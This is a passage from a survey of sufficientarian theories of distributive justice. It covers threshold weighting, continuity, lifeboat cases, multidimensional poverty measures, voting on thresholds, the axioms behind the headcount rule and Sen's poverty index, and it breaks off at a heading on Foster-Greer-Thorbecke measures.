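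Knight recommends weighted sufficientarianism, which balances bringing people to the threshold against other goals, such as total advantage, the position of the worse off, and responsibility. The result then depends on the weights. Suppose the threshold is 100, one person has 200 units and another has 99. If each unit up to the threshold counts for 101 and each unit above it counts for 1, this distribution has a value of 199 × 101 + 100 = 20,199. If both people had 100, the value would be 200 × 101 = 20,200, so the weighted view still favors taking 100 units from one person to give 1 to the other. It would not if each unit up to the threshold counted for less than 100.

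A weight of 20 or 30 would put people below the threshold first in most realistic choices without demanding such sacrifices. But anyone who proposes such a weight has to justify it, as well as the threshold and whatever general priority the worse off receive. Defenders of lexical priority do not need to choose a weight. Knight also assumes without argument that the threshold deserves special weight.

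### Tiny changes across the threshold

Another objection is that a tiny change in people's welfare can reverse a sufficientarian's ranking of two distributions. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and Continuity in Ethical Theory*, want rankings to be continuous, which means that if one distribution is better than another, the first should stay better after small enough changes to either. Their reason is that nobody can measure welfare exactly, so a ranking without continuity could depend on measurement error.

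The headcount rule, by which a distribution is better if more people in it have enough, violates continuity. With a threshold of 10, the rule ranks two people at 10 above one at 10 and one at 0. But if the first two each lose any amount, however small, neither has enough, and the rule ranks the second distribution higher.

Lexical priority has the same defect if benefits above the threshold matter. Suppose the threshold is 10. A distribution with one person at 1,000 and one at 10 is better than one with both at 10. But if the poorer person in the first distribution loses 0.01, that distribution becomes worse than the second, despite the other person's 990 extra units. A weighted view can avoid this. If units below the threshold count for 20 each, losing 0.01 lowers the total by only 0.2, which can change the ranking only if the totals were already close.

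Davies (2022) defends sufficientarians by pointing out that two distributions can be similar in welfare but differ in something else that matters, such as whether people chose them freely, so a sharp difference in ranking might be justified. Cato and Chung agree that things other than welfare may matter, but show that including them does not remove the problem. If the threshold is a level of autonomy, a tiny loss of autonomy can take people below it and reverse the ranking.

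Nielsen suggests that jumps are less troubling if the good can be fully satisfied. But a good can have an upper limit without any jump. In Cato and Chung's example, a person's autonomy rises steadily with income up to some point and then stays level.

They conclude that a sufficientarian has to accept discontinuity. This is true if reaching the threshold is meant to make a sudden difference, but their own mathematics shows that not every sufficientarian has to assume that. Someone who cares only about reducing shortfalls, and gives no extra credit for crossing the threshold, has a continuous ranking. If the threshold is 10, a person at 9.99 has a shortfall of 0.01, which is almost the same as none. That sufficientarian is still indifferent to everything above the threshold, and may also have trouble with lifeboat cases.

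### Lifeboats and prospect utilitarianism

Frankfurt's case of ten people with 40 units of medicine, where each needs 5 to survive, is what philosophers now call a lifeboat case. Equal shares would kill everyone, and unequal shares would save some. The headcount rule favors saving eight, which is the answer most people want. Chung (2017), in *Prospect utilitarianism*, argues that sufficientarians who have replaced that rule with priority for the worst off get the wrong answer. For example, if they value each person's share at its square root, which gives extra weight to low levels, giving all ten people 4 units is worth 10 × 2 = 20, while giving eight people 5 units and two people none is worth only about 17.9.

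Davies replies that Crisp and Huseby also take the size of a benefit into account, and saving a life is a very large benefit. This seems right if the numbers measure welfare. Someone who dies with four units of medicine is hardly better off than someone who dies with none, so the equal division does little for anybody. Chung's objection is much stronger against a view that gives priority according to units of medicine, but neither Crisp nor Huseby holds that view.

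Cato and Chung try to write down a formula that does what Davies wants. It adds up two kinds of loss for people below the threshold:

total loss = sum of weighted shortfalls + *b* × number of people below the threshold

Here *b* is a fixed penalty for each person who does not have enough. With square roots and Frankfurt's threshold of 5, the equal division has a loss of about 2.4 + 10*b*, and saving eight has a loss of about 4.5 + 2*b*. Saving eight is better than the equal division if *b* is more than about 0.26, but *b* must be more than about 1.64 for it to be better than saving seven and dividing the last five units among the other three. Cato and Chung prove that a large enough penalty always makes it best to save as many people as possible. But the penalty disappears when someone reaches the threshold, so the ranking is no longer continuous. They also object that the only reason to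 choose a large *b* is to get the answer one wanted.

Chung's own solution is prospect utilitarianism. It adds up everyone's utility, but takes the shape of each person's utility function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people make risky choices. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size, and each further unit of either matters less than the one before. Chung puts the reference point at the threshold, so utility rises most steeply near it but never jumps.

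Suppose that someone *s* units below the threshold has a utility of −2√*s*, and someone *s* units above it has √*s*. If all ten people have 4 units, their total utility is −20. If eight have 5 units and two have none, it is about −8.9, so prospect utilitarians save the eight. They would also tell the hospital to spread its donation, because extra units do more for people just above the threshold. Cato and Chung prove that utilitarian rankings are continuous, and this includes prospect utilitarianism.

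The drawback is that people far below the threshold do badly. With a threshold of 10 and the same formula, raising someone from 9 to 10 is worth 2, while raising someone from 1 to 2 is worth about 0.3. Raising the second person from 1 to 6 is still worth only 2. Favoring the person at 9 makes sense if the good is medicine and anyone below the threshold will die, but not if it is income and the person at 1 is much hungrier.

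Davies also notes that Chung still needs a threshold, which Chung defines as "adequate functioning", and that prospect theory does not support that threshold. The theory's reference point is usually a person's present position, which may be far from adequate. Prospect utilitarianism is therefore a good solution to the continuity problem, but it does not let those who doubt that thresholds matter avoid using one.

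### Thresholds as limits on claims

In *How Thresholds Matter*, Axelsen and Shields (2025) argue that sufficientarians and their critics have confused the bounds of justice with its demands. The bounds determine which claims are matters of justice. For example, a lonely man cannot demand that the state find him a fiancée, no matter how much happier he would be. The demands determine how to settle conflicts between claims within the bounds. Equality and priority are proposals for settling these conflicts.

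The negative thesis says that justice requires nothing more once everyone has enough. This is a claim about the bounds of justice, and an egalitarian could accept it too, but sufficientarians usually present it as a rival to equality and priority, and therefore as a demand. Axelsen and Shields think the thesis is incoherent as a demand but could be defended as a bound. The shift thesis is clearly a demand, because it concerns the weight of claims on both sides of the threshold.

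If the threshold is a bound, so that claims of justice end there, the hospital's patients have no such claim to the films. The fact that another division would be fairer does not refute this, just as the man's loneliness does not show that the state owes him a fiancée. A defender of the bound still has to explain why claims end at the threshold, and Axelsen and Shields consider three explanations.

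One possible reason that people above the threshold are owed nothing more is that the good stops being useful to them. If everyone needs 100 units of vitamin K, a person with 200 has no reason to object when some of it goes to a person with 99. But few goods are like vitamin K, because more resources can nearly always make someone a little healthier or more secure.

A more promising explanation is that justice has a limited aim, such as flourishing or freedom from duress, which people can fully achieve even when their lives could still improve. A critic can ask why justice should have only that aim, but egalitarians have to defend their basic aims too.

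The remaining explanation is about the purpose of the word "justice". Some feminists reserve "sexism" for disadvantages that women suffer, because using the word more widely would make it less effective against women's oppression. A sufficientarian might likewise refuse to count the complaints of the very rich as claims of justice. Axelsen and Shields accept that this explanation needs another argument to show why those complaints matter less.

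Treating the threshold as a bound changes what a defender has to prove, but the hospital's decision looks no fairer. Knight's objection about the size of advantages also becomes harder to answer, because the person at 200 would have no claim of justice to keep any of the 100 units above the threshold, and so nothing would weigh against the single unit that the person at 99 lacks.

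## How high the threshold should be, and of what good

Whether the person at 99 should get one more unit if someone else would lose 100 depends a good deal on what a level of 100 stands for. Most of us would accept the transfer if people below 100 starve, but few would if 100 is a comfortable retirement. Sufficientarians disagree widely about what makes a life good enough. Zameska lists contentment, autonomy and the "conditions of freedom" among their answers.

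### Contentment, basic needs and duress

By Frankfurt's standard, people have enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have. Timmer points out that these are two different tests. The first sets what Timmer calls a natural threshold, because whether someone is content is a fact about that person that a researcher could try to discover. Timmer calls the second kind of threshold political, since it depends on a judgement about what people owe each other. The natural test gives odd results because people who have learned to expect very little may be content in terrible conditions, while people with expensive tastes may never be content. The political test avoids both problems, but a housing ministry cannot apply it until someone has argued for a specific figure.

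A threshold set at basic needs is easier to apply. Nearly everyone agrees that people need food, shelter and some health care, and officials can check whether they have them. But a person can have all of these and still have very little chance of a good life.

In *Freedom from Duress*, a late draft of their 2015 article, Axelsen and Nielsen therefore set a higher threshold. They borrow "duress" from criminal law, where serious pressure on an offender reduces the blame. For them, the pressure has to be strong enough to impede any normal person in a central area of life, such as health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful relations with others or political freedom. They are concerned with opportunity, so someone who turns down a good chance of an education is not under duress. They say that freedom from duress lets people succeed, whereas meeting basic needs only lets them survive.

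Axelsen and Nielsen also argue that welfare is the wrong good to measure. They imagine two societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough opportunity in the central areas of life. In Squandaria, some people are in poor health and others never learned to think critically, but people enjoy the superb facilities for counting blades of grass so much that this makes up for the lost welfare. If only welfare matters, the two societies are equally good, but Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is clearly better.

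A defender of a welfare threshold could reply that if the grass-counters really are as well off, nothing is wrong. The example is more convincing as an argument about what people can ask of each other. I can reasonably ask my neighbours to help pay for a clinic, because anyone can see why a person needs one, but not for a better lawn for counting grass. That is a reason to define the threshold by particular goods, though it does not settle how much of each is enough.

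### Too low or too high

A low threshold makes the negative thesis hard to believe. If enough means food and shelter, a sufficientarian who accepts that thesis cannot object to a country where everyone is fed and housed but only the rich can send their children to secondary school. Casal similarly points out, about Crisp's Beverly Hills case, that the negative thesis also applies to inequality between the super-rich and people who only just have enough.

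The same gap appears in debates about compensation for climate damage. Mintz-Woo (2026), in *Sufficientarianism, Thresholds, and Climate Loss and Damage*, objects that Laura García-Portela defines harm as falling below a threshold, which leaves it unclear how to respond to climate impacts above it. For example, a family may lose half of a large farm to the sea and still have enough.

Raising the threshold makes indifference above it more plausible, but it also puts people with very different problems below it. Timmer discusses an example from Shields in which the threshold is 100, a level at which people are very well off. One person is at 99 and another is at 1. We can raise the first person to 100 or the second to 99. If all that matters is how many people reach the threshold, we should help the person at 99.

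Adding up shortfalls, rather than counting the people above the threshold, gives the right answer in this case, since 98 units remove far more shortfall than one does. But when the benefits are the same size, a plain sum of shortfalls ranks raising someone from 1 to 2 no higher than raising someone from 98 to 99. Crisp's extra priority for the worse off below the threshold would favor the person at 1. The higher the threshold, though, the more cases this priority decides, until the view is close to prioritarianism with an upper limit.

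Some sufficientarians try to avoid this problem by setting several thresholds on one scale. Yitzhak Benbaji proposes an ordered series, with more priority for reaching the lower ones. With thresholds at 10 and 100, Shields's person at 1 comes first because 98 units take that person past 10. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) describes two versions of Robert Huseby's view, each with two thresholds. In the 2010 version, the upper threshold is contentment, and both the positive and negative theses apply to it. The lower threshold, basic needs, identifies people who might take priority among those without enough. In the 2020 version, the positive thesis applies to the lower threshold and the negative thesis to the upper one, so inequality among people between the two can still matter, even though none of them is desperate.

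Huseby's later version seems to me the better answer to the dilemma, because it no longer uses one number for two purposes. Benbaji's version has a problem with the bands between thresholds. Basili and colleagues describe Benbaji as indifferent between positions within a band, so with thresholds at 10 and 100, a rise from 99 to 100 would count but a rise from 11 to 99 would not. More thresholds would narrow the bands, but a scale with a threshold every few units is hard to distinguish from a prioritarian's declining weights.

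Stacked thresholds can also conflict. Suppose one distribution has two people at 100 and one at 5, and another has two people at 50 and one at 10. The first has more people above the upper threshold and the second has more above the lower one, so a theory with both thresholds needs a rule for choosing between the distributions. Other writers add a limit above which people have too much. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who accept either a minimum or a limit have good reasons to accept both.

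### Is every threshold arbitrary?

For each of these thresholds, one can ask why it is not slightly higher or lower. This arbitrariness objection is probably the most common objection to sufficientarianism. One response is to derive the threshold from goods that everybody needs. Davies (2024), in *What do 'humans' need?*, argues that thresholds derived this way tend to be too low or to leave some individuals out.

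Timmer's simplest reply is that the good itself sometimes determines the threshold. If justice is concerned with people being well nourished, the threshold is the amount of food that makes a person well nourished, and more food does not make the person better nourished in any way that matters. Timmer extends this to any aim that people can achieve completely, such as freedom from deprivation, since someone who is free from deprivation cannot become "extremely free" from it.

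Another reply is that some people can be clearly below a threshold even when its exact level is unclear, just as day differs from night although no exact moment separates them. After the tsunami of 26 December 2004, nobody needed an exact threshold to know that many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand lacked food, housing and medical care.

This is right about the tsunami, but whoever administers a benefit also has to decide about people near the threshold. Timmer suggests treating doubtful cases as below the threshold, or putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a person has enough. Both suggestions are sensible, but the administrator still has to decide where the doubtful cases begin.

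The objection that the threshold is arbitrary is much more serious for views that give lexical priority to people below it than for views that give them modest extra weight. Suppose there are equally good reasons for setting the threshold at 9 or at 11. Under lexical priority, benefits to a person at 10 take precedence over any benefits to people with enough if the threshold is 11, but have no priority if it is 9, and nobody can justify choosing one number over the other. With a modest extra weight, the same choice makes only a modest difference.

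### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold, such as the calories a person needs to stay alive, does not depend on what other people have. A relative threshold, such as 60 per cent of the median income (the income of the person in the middle), changes with the distribution. Some relative thresholds always leave some people below them. If the poorest tenth of the population counts as poor by definition, a government can never end poverty, however rich the country becomes.

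Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, treat the threshold as a kind of poverty line and prefer a fixed one. Their reason is that under a relative line, a country with a very high median income may count as poorer than a country with a very low one. Two countries of five people each show how this happens:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
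|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 50, 90, 100, 110, 150 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Median | 100 | 9 |
| Relative threshold (60 per cent of median) | 60 | 5.4 |
| People below the relative threshold | 1 | 0 |
| People below an absolute threshold of 10 | 0 | 3 |

By the relative threshold, only the rich country has poverty, although its poorest citizen has more than four times as much as anyone in the poor country. If everyone's income in the poor country halved, still nobody there would be below the threshold.

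Still, the person at 50 may have a real complaint if the others' money buys political influence, which Axelsen and Nielsen count as a positional good (one whose value to a person depends on how much others have). In their example, aristocrats get two votes each and everyone else keeps one, which makes the commoners lesser citizens in law. To have enough political standing, people therefore need an equal or nearly equal number of votes. Housing is different, because a decent flat stays decent when someone else buys a mansion.

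On this view, the threshold for standing is absolute, but the money or votes a person needs to reach it increase with what others have. A relative income threshold is therefore a rough guide to one kind of deprivation within a country, but a bad way to compare how many people in different countries have enough to eat.

The World Bank's international poverty line shows how much the level of a threshold matters. The Bank uses the line to estimate how many people live in extreme poverty, and applies it to every country after adjusting for local prices. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15 a day to $3.00. Part of the rise came from switching from 2017 to 2021 prices. The Bank bases the line on the national poverty lines of low-income countries, and some of those had also gone up.

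The Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent of the world's population. The share of people above the line therefore fell from 91 to 89.5 per cent, although nobody's life in 2022 had changed. The same update included a new household survey from India that lowered the count, so the higher line alone would have added more than 125 million people. Even $3.00 is a very low threshold. Close to half of the world's people are below the Bank's $8.30 line, which it considers more typical of upper-middle-income countries.

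Adler and colleagues recommend testing how results change under different thresholds. This seems like the minimum to expect from anyone who reports a single figure for the share of people who have enough.

### A threshold for each good

Freedom from duress requires a separate threshold in each central area of life, and a surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Timmer calls such thresholds horizontal, to distinguish them from the vertical ones that Benbaji and Huseby place at different levels of a single scale.

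Separate thresholds also allow an answer different from Huseby's to cases of discrimination against people who have plenty. If an employer rejects a well-off applicant because of his race, Axelsen and Nielsen can say that the applicant lacks enough social standing, however much money he has.

Setting a separate threshold for each good makes it hard to say who is worse off. If one person has poor health and high status, and another has good health and low status, it is unclear who should get help first. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that the choice is difficult, and that putting health and status on one scale would hide this. On their view, whoever isn't helped first is still under duress and still has a claim. But an agency that has to report how many people have enough needs a rule for combining the goods.

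The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster published the best-known rule in 2011. It has two kinds of cutoff. The first is a threshold for each good, which shows what each person lacks. The second is the number of goods a person must lack, with weights if some goods matter more, before the person counts as poor. Suppose there are four equally important goods, each with a threshold of 10:

| | Income | Health | Schooling | Housing | Goods lacking |
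|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 12 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Sam | 8 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Tom | 40 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 1 |

If the second cutoff is one good, all three people are poor. This cutoff matches freedom from duress. If it is two, only Sam is poor, and if it is four, nobody is. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with Oxford researchers, uses ten indicators of health, education and living standards. It counts people as poor if the indicators on which they are deprived carry at least a third of the total weight.

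Alkire and Foster then multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of goods they lack. With a second cutoff of two, the result is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If Sam also lost his housing, the share of poor people would stay at 1/3, but the combined figure would rise to 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/4.

A second cutoff sets how many thresholds a person must miss to count as deprived. Setting it above one excludes people with a single minor lack. But it also excludes Tom, who is gravely ill but misses only the health threshold, and includes Sam, who falls just short of two thresholds. Giving health extra weight would include Tom, but it would also include anyone slightly below the health threshold.

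Basili and colleagues define enough in several goods more generally, using a list of alternative combinations. A person has enough if they match or exceed at least one combination in every good. For example, a person might have enough with 12 units of health and 10 of schooling, or with 10 of health and 12 of schooling. No combination on the list may require at least as much of every good as another does, because it would then be redundant. A separate threshold for each good, with no trade-offs, is the special case in which the list has one entry. The Alkire–Foster rule with a cutoff of two out of four also fits, because its list has four entries, each requiring a person to meet three of the thresholds and allowing any level of the fourth good.

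### Who sets the threshold

Somebody has to choose the goods, the levels and any second cutoff, but Basili and colleagues find very little in the literature on sufficientarianism about who that should be. Crisp appeals to the compassion of an impartial spectator. Nicole Hassoun asks what a reasonable, free and caring person would regard as necessary for a minimally good life. Both proposals describe a good judge, but real judges who try to meet the description may well disagree. Timmer's political version lets a fair democratic procedure settle the level, as long as people can challenge the result later.

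A vote could go wrong if people misreport their views to influence the outcome. Suppose five members of a committee sincerely favour thresholds of 6, 8, 10, 14 and 30, and the committee takes the average, which is 13.6. The member who favours 30 can raise the average to 30 by claiming to favour 112.

Majority voting avoids this problem. The committee sets the threshold at the lowest level that most members say is enough. Only two of the five members say 9 is enough, but three say 10 is, so the threshold is 10, the middle proposal. The member who favours 30 gains nothing by claiming 112, because the middle proposal is still 10. If the member who favours 14 claims to favour 7 instead, the middle proposal drops to 8, which is further from 14.

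Basili and colleagues prove that when members propose lists of combinations of several goods, simple majority also selects a single list if the number of voters is odd, and no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting. The proof requires each good to have a finite number of levels. Suppose three members propose minimum levels of health and schooling of (12, 8), (8, 12) and (10, 10). A person at (12, 10) meets the first and third proposals, and a person at (10, 12) meets the second and third. A person at (10, 10) meets only the third. The majority's list therefore has two entries, (12, 10) and (10, 12), even though each member proposed only one. For an even number of voters, Basili and colleagues suggest choosing a president at random and giving that person two votes.

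The result depends on voters' preferences being single-peaked, which means that each voter has one favourite threshold and never prefers a more distant threshold to one that lies between it and the favourite. This is reasonable when people are only judging what enough is, but less reasonable when the threshold also determines who gets money. The member who favours 14 might think that a threshold of 10 would spread the programme's budget too thinly to help anyone, and so prefer 8, where the money would at least reach the poorest. That member would gain by claiming to favour 7. An applicant at 9 might have no single favourite and want only a threshold above 9.

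Sincere voting also does not guarantee a decent threshold. If three of the five members are comfortable and honestly believe that 4 is enough, the committee will choose 4 or lower, whatever the other two say. Axelsen and Nielsen insist that majority preference alone does not determine which areas of life are central, and they want any list of those areas to stay open to public criticism. Particularly if none of its members has ever had to live on 4, the committee would do well not to treat the majority's choice of threshold as final and to keep it open to public criticism too.

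## Counting people above the threshold or measuring how far others fall short

After a committee sets a threshold, someone still has to compare outcomes in which some people are below it. The simplest method is to count the people who have enough. Frankfurt wanted that number to be as high as possible, or, in a phrase that Timmer quotes, he wanted to "maximize the incidence of sufficiency". The alternative is to measure how far below the threshold people are and prefer outcomes with smaller shortfalls. The two methods often give the same result, but they differ when the only way to get a few people over the threshold is to leave others much further below it.

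### The headcount rule and its axioms

Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, state the counting method exactly. They put well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest levels a person can attain. Write *n*(*a*, *t*) for the number of people in distribution *a* who are at or above the threshold *t*. Then:

*a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if *n*(*a*, *t*) ≥ *n*(*b*, *t*)

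The headcount rule ranks distributions by the number of people above the threshold. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the share above the threshold, since the share is that number divided by the population size.

The three economists then ask which more basic principles lead to this rule. They find four conditions, or axioms, on a ranking of distributions:

1. Monotonicity: if nobody is worse off in *a* than in *b* and somebody is better off, *a* is at least as good as *b*. It need not be better.
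2. Separability: if a person has the same level in both distributions, that level makes no difference to the ranking. Changing it from 0.2 in both to 0.9 in both leaves the ranking as it was.
3. Absolute individual improvement: suppose *a* is better than *b*. If one person then rises to 1 in *a*, and that person's level in *b* changes to anything at all, *b* does not become better than *a*.
4. Prioritarian threshold: there is a level between 0 and 1 such that it is better for everyone to be exactly at that level than for one person to be below it while all the others share some other level, however high.

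The third axiom is the least familiar. Alcantud and colleagues reason that the best possible life is surely a good life wherever the threshold is, so raising someone to it should not count against a distribution. If two people have levels of 0.9 and 0.2 in *a*, and 0.3 and 0.4 in *b*, a utilitarian prefers *a*, with a total of 1.1 against 0.7. If the first person is then raised to 1, the best possible level, in *a* and to 0.95 in *b*, the totals become 1.2 and 1.35, and the utilitarian switches to *b*. The axiom forbids this switch, even though the second person has 0.2 more in *b* and the first has only 0.05 less. The headcount rule with a threshold of 0.5 obeys the axiom, because one person is above the threshold in *a* and none in *b* before the change, and one is above it in each afterwards. Alcantud and colleagues accept that the axiom can be harsh on the second person.

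They prove that a complete and consistent ranking meets all four axioms if and only if it is the headcount rule for some threshold. One step in the proof shows why there can be only one threshold. Suppose that 0.4 and 0.6 both satisfied the fourth axiom. Because 0.4 does, (0.4, 0.4) is better than (0.6, 0). Raising the second person to 1 in the first distribution and to 0.6 in the second gives (0.4, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). By the third axiom, (0.4, 1) is at least as good as (0.6, 0.6). But this contradicts the assumption that 0.6 satisfies the fourth axiom, which makes (0.6, 0.6) better than (0.4, 1). The same reasoning rules out maximin, for which every level between 0 and 1 satisfies the fourth axiom.

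Frankfurt's negative thesis follows from the axioms too, since they make all distributions in which everyone has enough equally good.

A theorem like this does not defend the rule, since anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable has a reason to reject the rule. The three economists say so themselves, and they give an example that may well persuade people to reject it. The threshold is 1/2. Two people have 5/8 and 0 in the first distribution, and 3/8 and 1/4 in the second. Everybody else has 1 in both. (With the threshold rescaled to 10, the two people have 12.5 and 0, or 7.5 and 5.) Moving from the first distribution to the second transfers 1/4 from the better-off person to the person with nothing, and the better-off person still has more afterwards. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard condition in work on inequality, such a transfer makes things no worse. The headcount rule still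 ranks the first distribution higher, because one more person there has enough.

One defence of counting people above the threshold compares it to triage. When the only options are that one person has a decent life or nobody does, choosing the one is not so implausible. The comparison fits Frankfurt's medicine example, where four units do nobody any good, but it fits less well if 7.5 and 5 are incomes on which two people could just about manage.

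The rule also treats many distributions as equally good. If everyone rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the count is zero before and after. Casal argued that no choice of threshold answers both complaints. An obvious fix is to count first and break ties with a second rule, such as the greatest total. This would favor the rise from 0.1 to 0.4, but it wouldn't help the person at 0 in the example, because the counts there differ and there is no tie to break.

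Breaking ties also has a drawback for anyone drawn to the rule by its respect for individuals. Alcantud and colleagues show that a liberal principle called noninterference can replace the first and third axioms. Suppose *a* is better than *b*, and then one person's level falls in both, or rises in both, while nobody else's changes. Noninterference requires that society not reverse its ranking against that person. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's view that society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves. But a ranking that satisfies noninterference and also counts every gain shared by everyone as an improvement must let a single person's level decide every comparison in which that level differs. To avoid this, anyone who breaks ties in favour of general improvements has to give up noninterference.

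### Deriving the count without mentioning a threshold

The fourth axiom is that a threshold exists, so someone who doubts that thresholds matter can reject it. Two later papers derive the headcount rule from conditions that don't refer to a threshold.

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, rank allocations of goods such as food and clean water instead of levels of well-being. Their main axiom, sufficientarian judgment, applies when everyone starts with the same bundle of goods. If a change to Alice's bundle makes society worse, no change to Bob's bundle can make up any part of the loss. For example, if (0, 5), where Alice has 0 and Bob has 5, is worse than (5, 5), then (0, 7) is no better than (0, 5).

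This axiom, together with separability and symmetry (it does not matter who has which bundle), is enough to produce the headcount rule. Suppose there were three grades of bundle, good, middling and bad, and that Alice and Bob both start with middling ones. Moving Alice to a bad bundle makes society worse, so by the axiom it would not then help to move Bob from middling to good. By separability, whether Bob's move is an improvement cannot depend on what Alice has. Bob's move is therefore never an improvement, which means that good and middling are the same grade. Since there are at most two grades, society is judged by the number of people in the higher one.

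The axiom is much stronger than an absolute priority for the worst off, which is how Chambers and Ye describe it. They also consider a weaker version, in which Bob's gain can help but can never bring society all the way back to where it started. For two people, the weaker version (with the same other axioms) leads to leximin, a refinement of maximin that compares the worst-off people first and the next worst-off if those are tied. The weaker version is therefore enough for someone who wants to put the worst off first. Getting two grades requires the further assumption that Bob's gain is worth nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 2 units of food, which is far too little, and Alice drops to 1. Under the stronger axiom, anyone who thinks her loss matters must also accept that raising Bob from 2 to 50 would be no improvement. The headcount rule avoids this conclusion only by giving Alice's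 loss no weight.

The axiom also leaves open which bundles belong in the higher grade. Ferreira and Savva (2025), in *Having enough and not having too much*, point out that it is equally compatible with counting the people between a floor and a ceiling, which would exclude both a beggar and a billionaire. Their rule combines sufficiency with limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount. To characterize it, they add an axiom that there is some equal distribution from which moving one person either to nothing or to the maximum makes society worse. To get a threshold with no ceiling, Chambers and Ye have to add that having more never makes a sufficient bundle insufficient.

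Basili and colleagues begin with rules that grade each person 1 or 0 based on what everyone has. They impose three conditions: having more never lowers a person's grade, a person's grade does not depend on what others have, and the same standard applies to everyone. The second condition excludes, for example, a rule that gives 0 to anyone if somebody else has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. If each good has a finite number of levels, any rule that meets the three conditions and can grade everyone 1 or everyone 0 amounts to a threshold or a list of alternative thresholds. This is because if a bundle of goods gets a 1, so does every larger bundle, and the smallest bundles that get a 1 are the thresholds.

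The count then follows if a ranking that respects the grades meets two more conditions. The ranking must not depend on who has which bundle, and it must place an outcome higher when one person's grade rises from 0 to 1 and everybody else's stays the same.

These conditions are much easier to accept than the axiom about Alice and Bob, but largely because the grades are yes-or-no from the start. If the threshold is 10, someone who thinks that a person at 9 is doing better than a person at 1 cannot express this in grades of 0 and 1. Both derivations help show what the headcount rule commits people to, but neither gives an independent reason for thinking that only two grades matter.

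### Shields's objection and Timmer's defence

Shields's case of two people at 99 and 1, with a threshold of 100, is an objection to the headcount rule. Under this rule, giving 1 unit to the first person is better than giving 98 to the second, which seems clearly wrong.

Timmer replies that this is an objection to giving the count lexical priority over everything else. A sufficientarian can treat the number of people who have enough as one reason among others. Timmer illustrates this with three distributions and a threshold of 10:

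| | First person | Second person | People with enough | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| G | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

A sufficientarian can prefer both G to F and F to H by holding that getting the first person to the threshold is worth one unit of the second person's welfare but not seven. Suppose that each person who reaches the threshold adds a bonus that cancels *b* units of shortfall. G then beats F if *b* is positive, and F beats H if *b* is less than 6. In Shields's case, the person at 1 gets the 98 units if *b* is less than 97.

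A critic could say that this only makes the problem smaller, since there would still be some reason to give the unit to the person at 99. Timmer answers that a principle that is implausible on its own can still be plausible as part of a larger view. That seems right, because we can accept that it is a little better for the person at 99 to reach 100 and still help the person at 1.

Timmer goes further and argues that all sufficientarians should count the people above the threshold, because if having enough is valuable in itself, a distribution where more people have enough must have some distinctive value. This step is less secure. Someone who cares only about reducing shortfalls already thinks that a rise from 9 to 10 is an improvement, by one unit, but denies that the last unit brings a bonus that the one before it did not. Whether there is such a bonus depends on the good. The fifth unit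 of Frankfurt's medicine saves a life, but the last pound below an income threshold buys about as much as the pound before.

Timmer also mentions a version that avoids choosing a bonus. It ranks distributions first by some principle for people below the threshold and uses the count only to break ties. If that principle is to minimize total shortfall, the order is the same as before, since F and G tie at 3, G ranks higher on the count, and H comes last. The same rule would save eight of Frankfurt's ten patients, because the total shortfall is the same either way. But such ties are rare outside examples, so in practice the count would rarely affect the ranking.

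Someone who relies only on the count must rank G and H as equally good, and both above F, because G and H each have one person out of two with enough. The reason to prefer F to H is that the second person has 8 in F and 1 in H, which the count leaves out. Timmer's defence therefore works for counting as part of a theory, but not as the sole measure of how well people are doing. Timmer agrees that Shields's objection is valid against Frankfurt's own statement of the view.

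### Sen's critique of the headcount

Economists who study poverty had this argument about a decade before Frankfurt's essay. In *Poverty*, Amartya Sen (1976) proposed a new measure because he thought the existing ones had serious faults. He separated the problem of deciding who is poor from the problem of combining information about the poor into one number. Most earlier work was on the first problem. For the second, the usual method was just to divide the number of poor people by the population, which gives the share below the threshold, *H*. Participants in a long debate about whether rural poverty in India had increased relied almost entirely on *H*, even though they corrected the consumption data and price indices with great care.

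Sen objected that *H* stays the same if all the poor become much poorer. It also takes no account of how income is distributed among them. He put this as two conditions that a measure of poverty should satisfy:

1. Monotonicity: if a poor person's income falls and nothing else changes, measured poverty rises. (This is stricter than the axiom of the same name for the headcount rule.)
2. Transfer: if a poor person gives income to someone richer and nothing else changes, measured poverty rises.

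*H* fails both, and it can even improve when a poorer person gives to a richer one. Suppose the threshold is 10 units and two people have 9 and 4. If the poorer person gives one unit to the other, they have 10 and 3, and the share below the threshold falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Another common measure was the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because a transfer between two people who both stay poor leaves the total unchanged.

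Sen therefore weighted each poor person's shortfall by rank. If there are 20 poor people, the shortfall of the poorest counts 20 times, the next poorest 19 times, and so on down to once for the least poor. Part of the justification was that people feel poorer the lower they are on the scale. For large numbers of poor people, the result is:

*S* = *H* × [*I* + (1 − *I*) × *G*]

*I* is the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the threshold, and *G* is the Gini coefficient among the poor. If all the poor have the same income, *G* is zero and the index is *H* × *I*. As their incomes become more unequal, the index rises towards *H*.

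### The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measures

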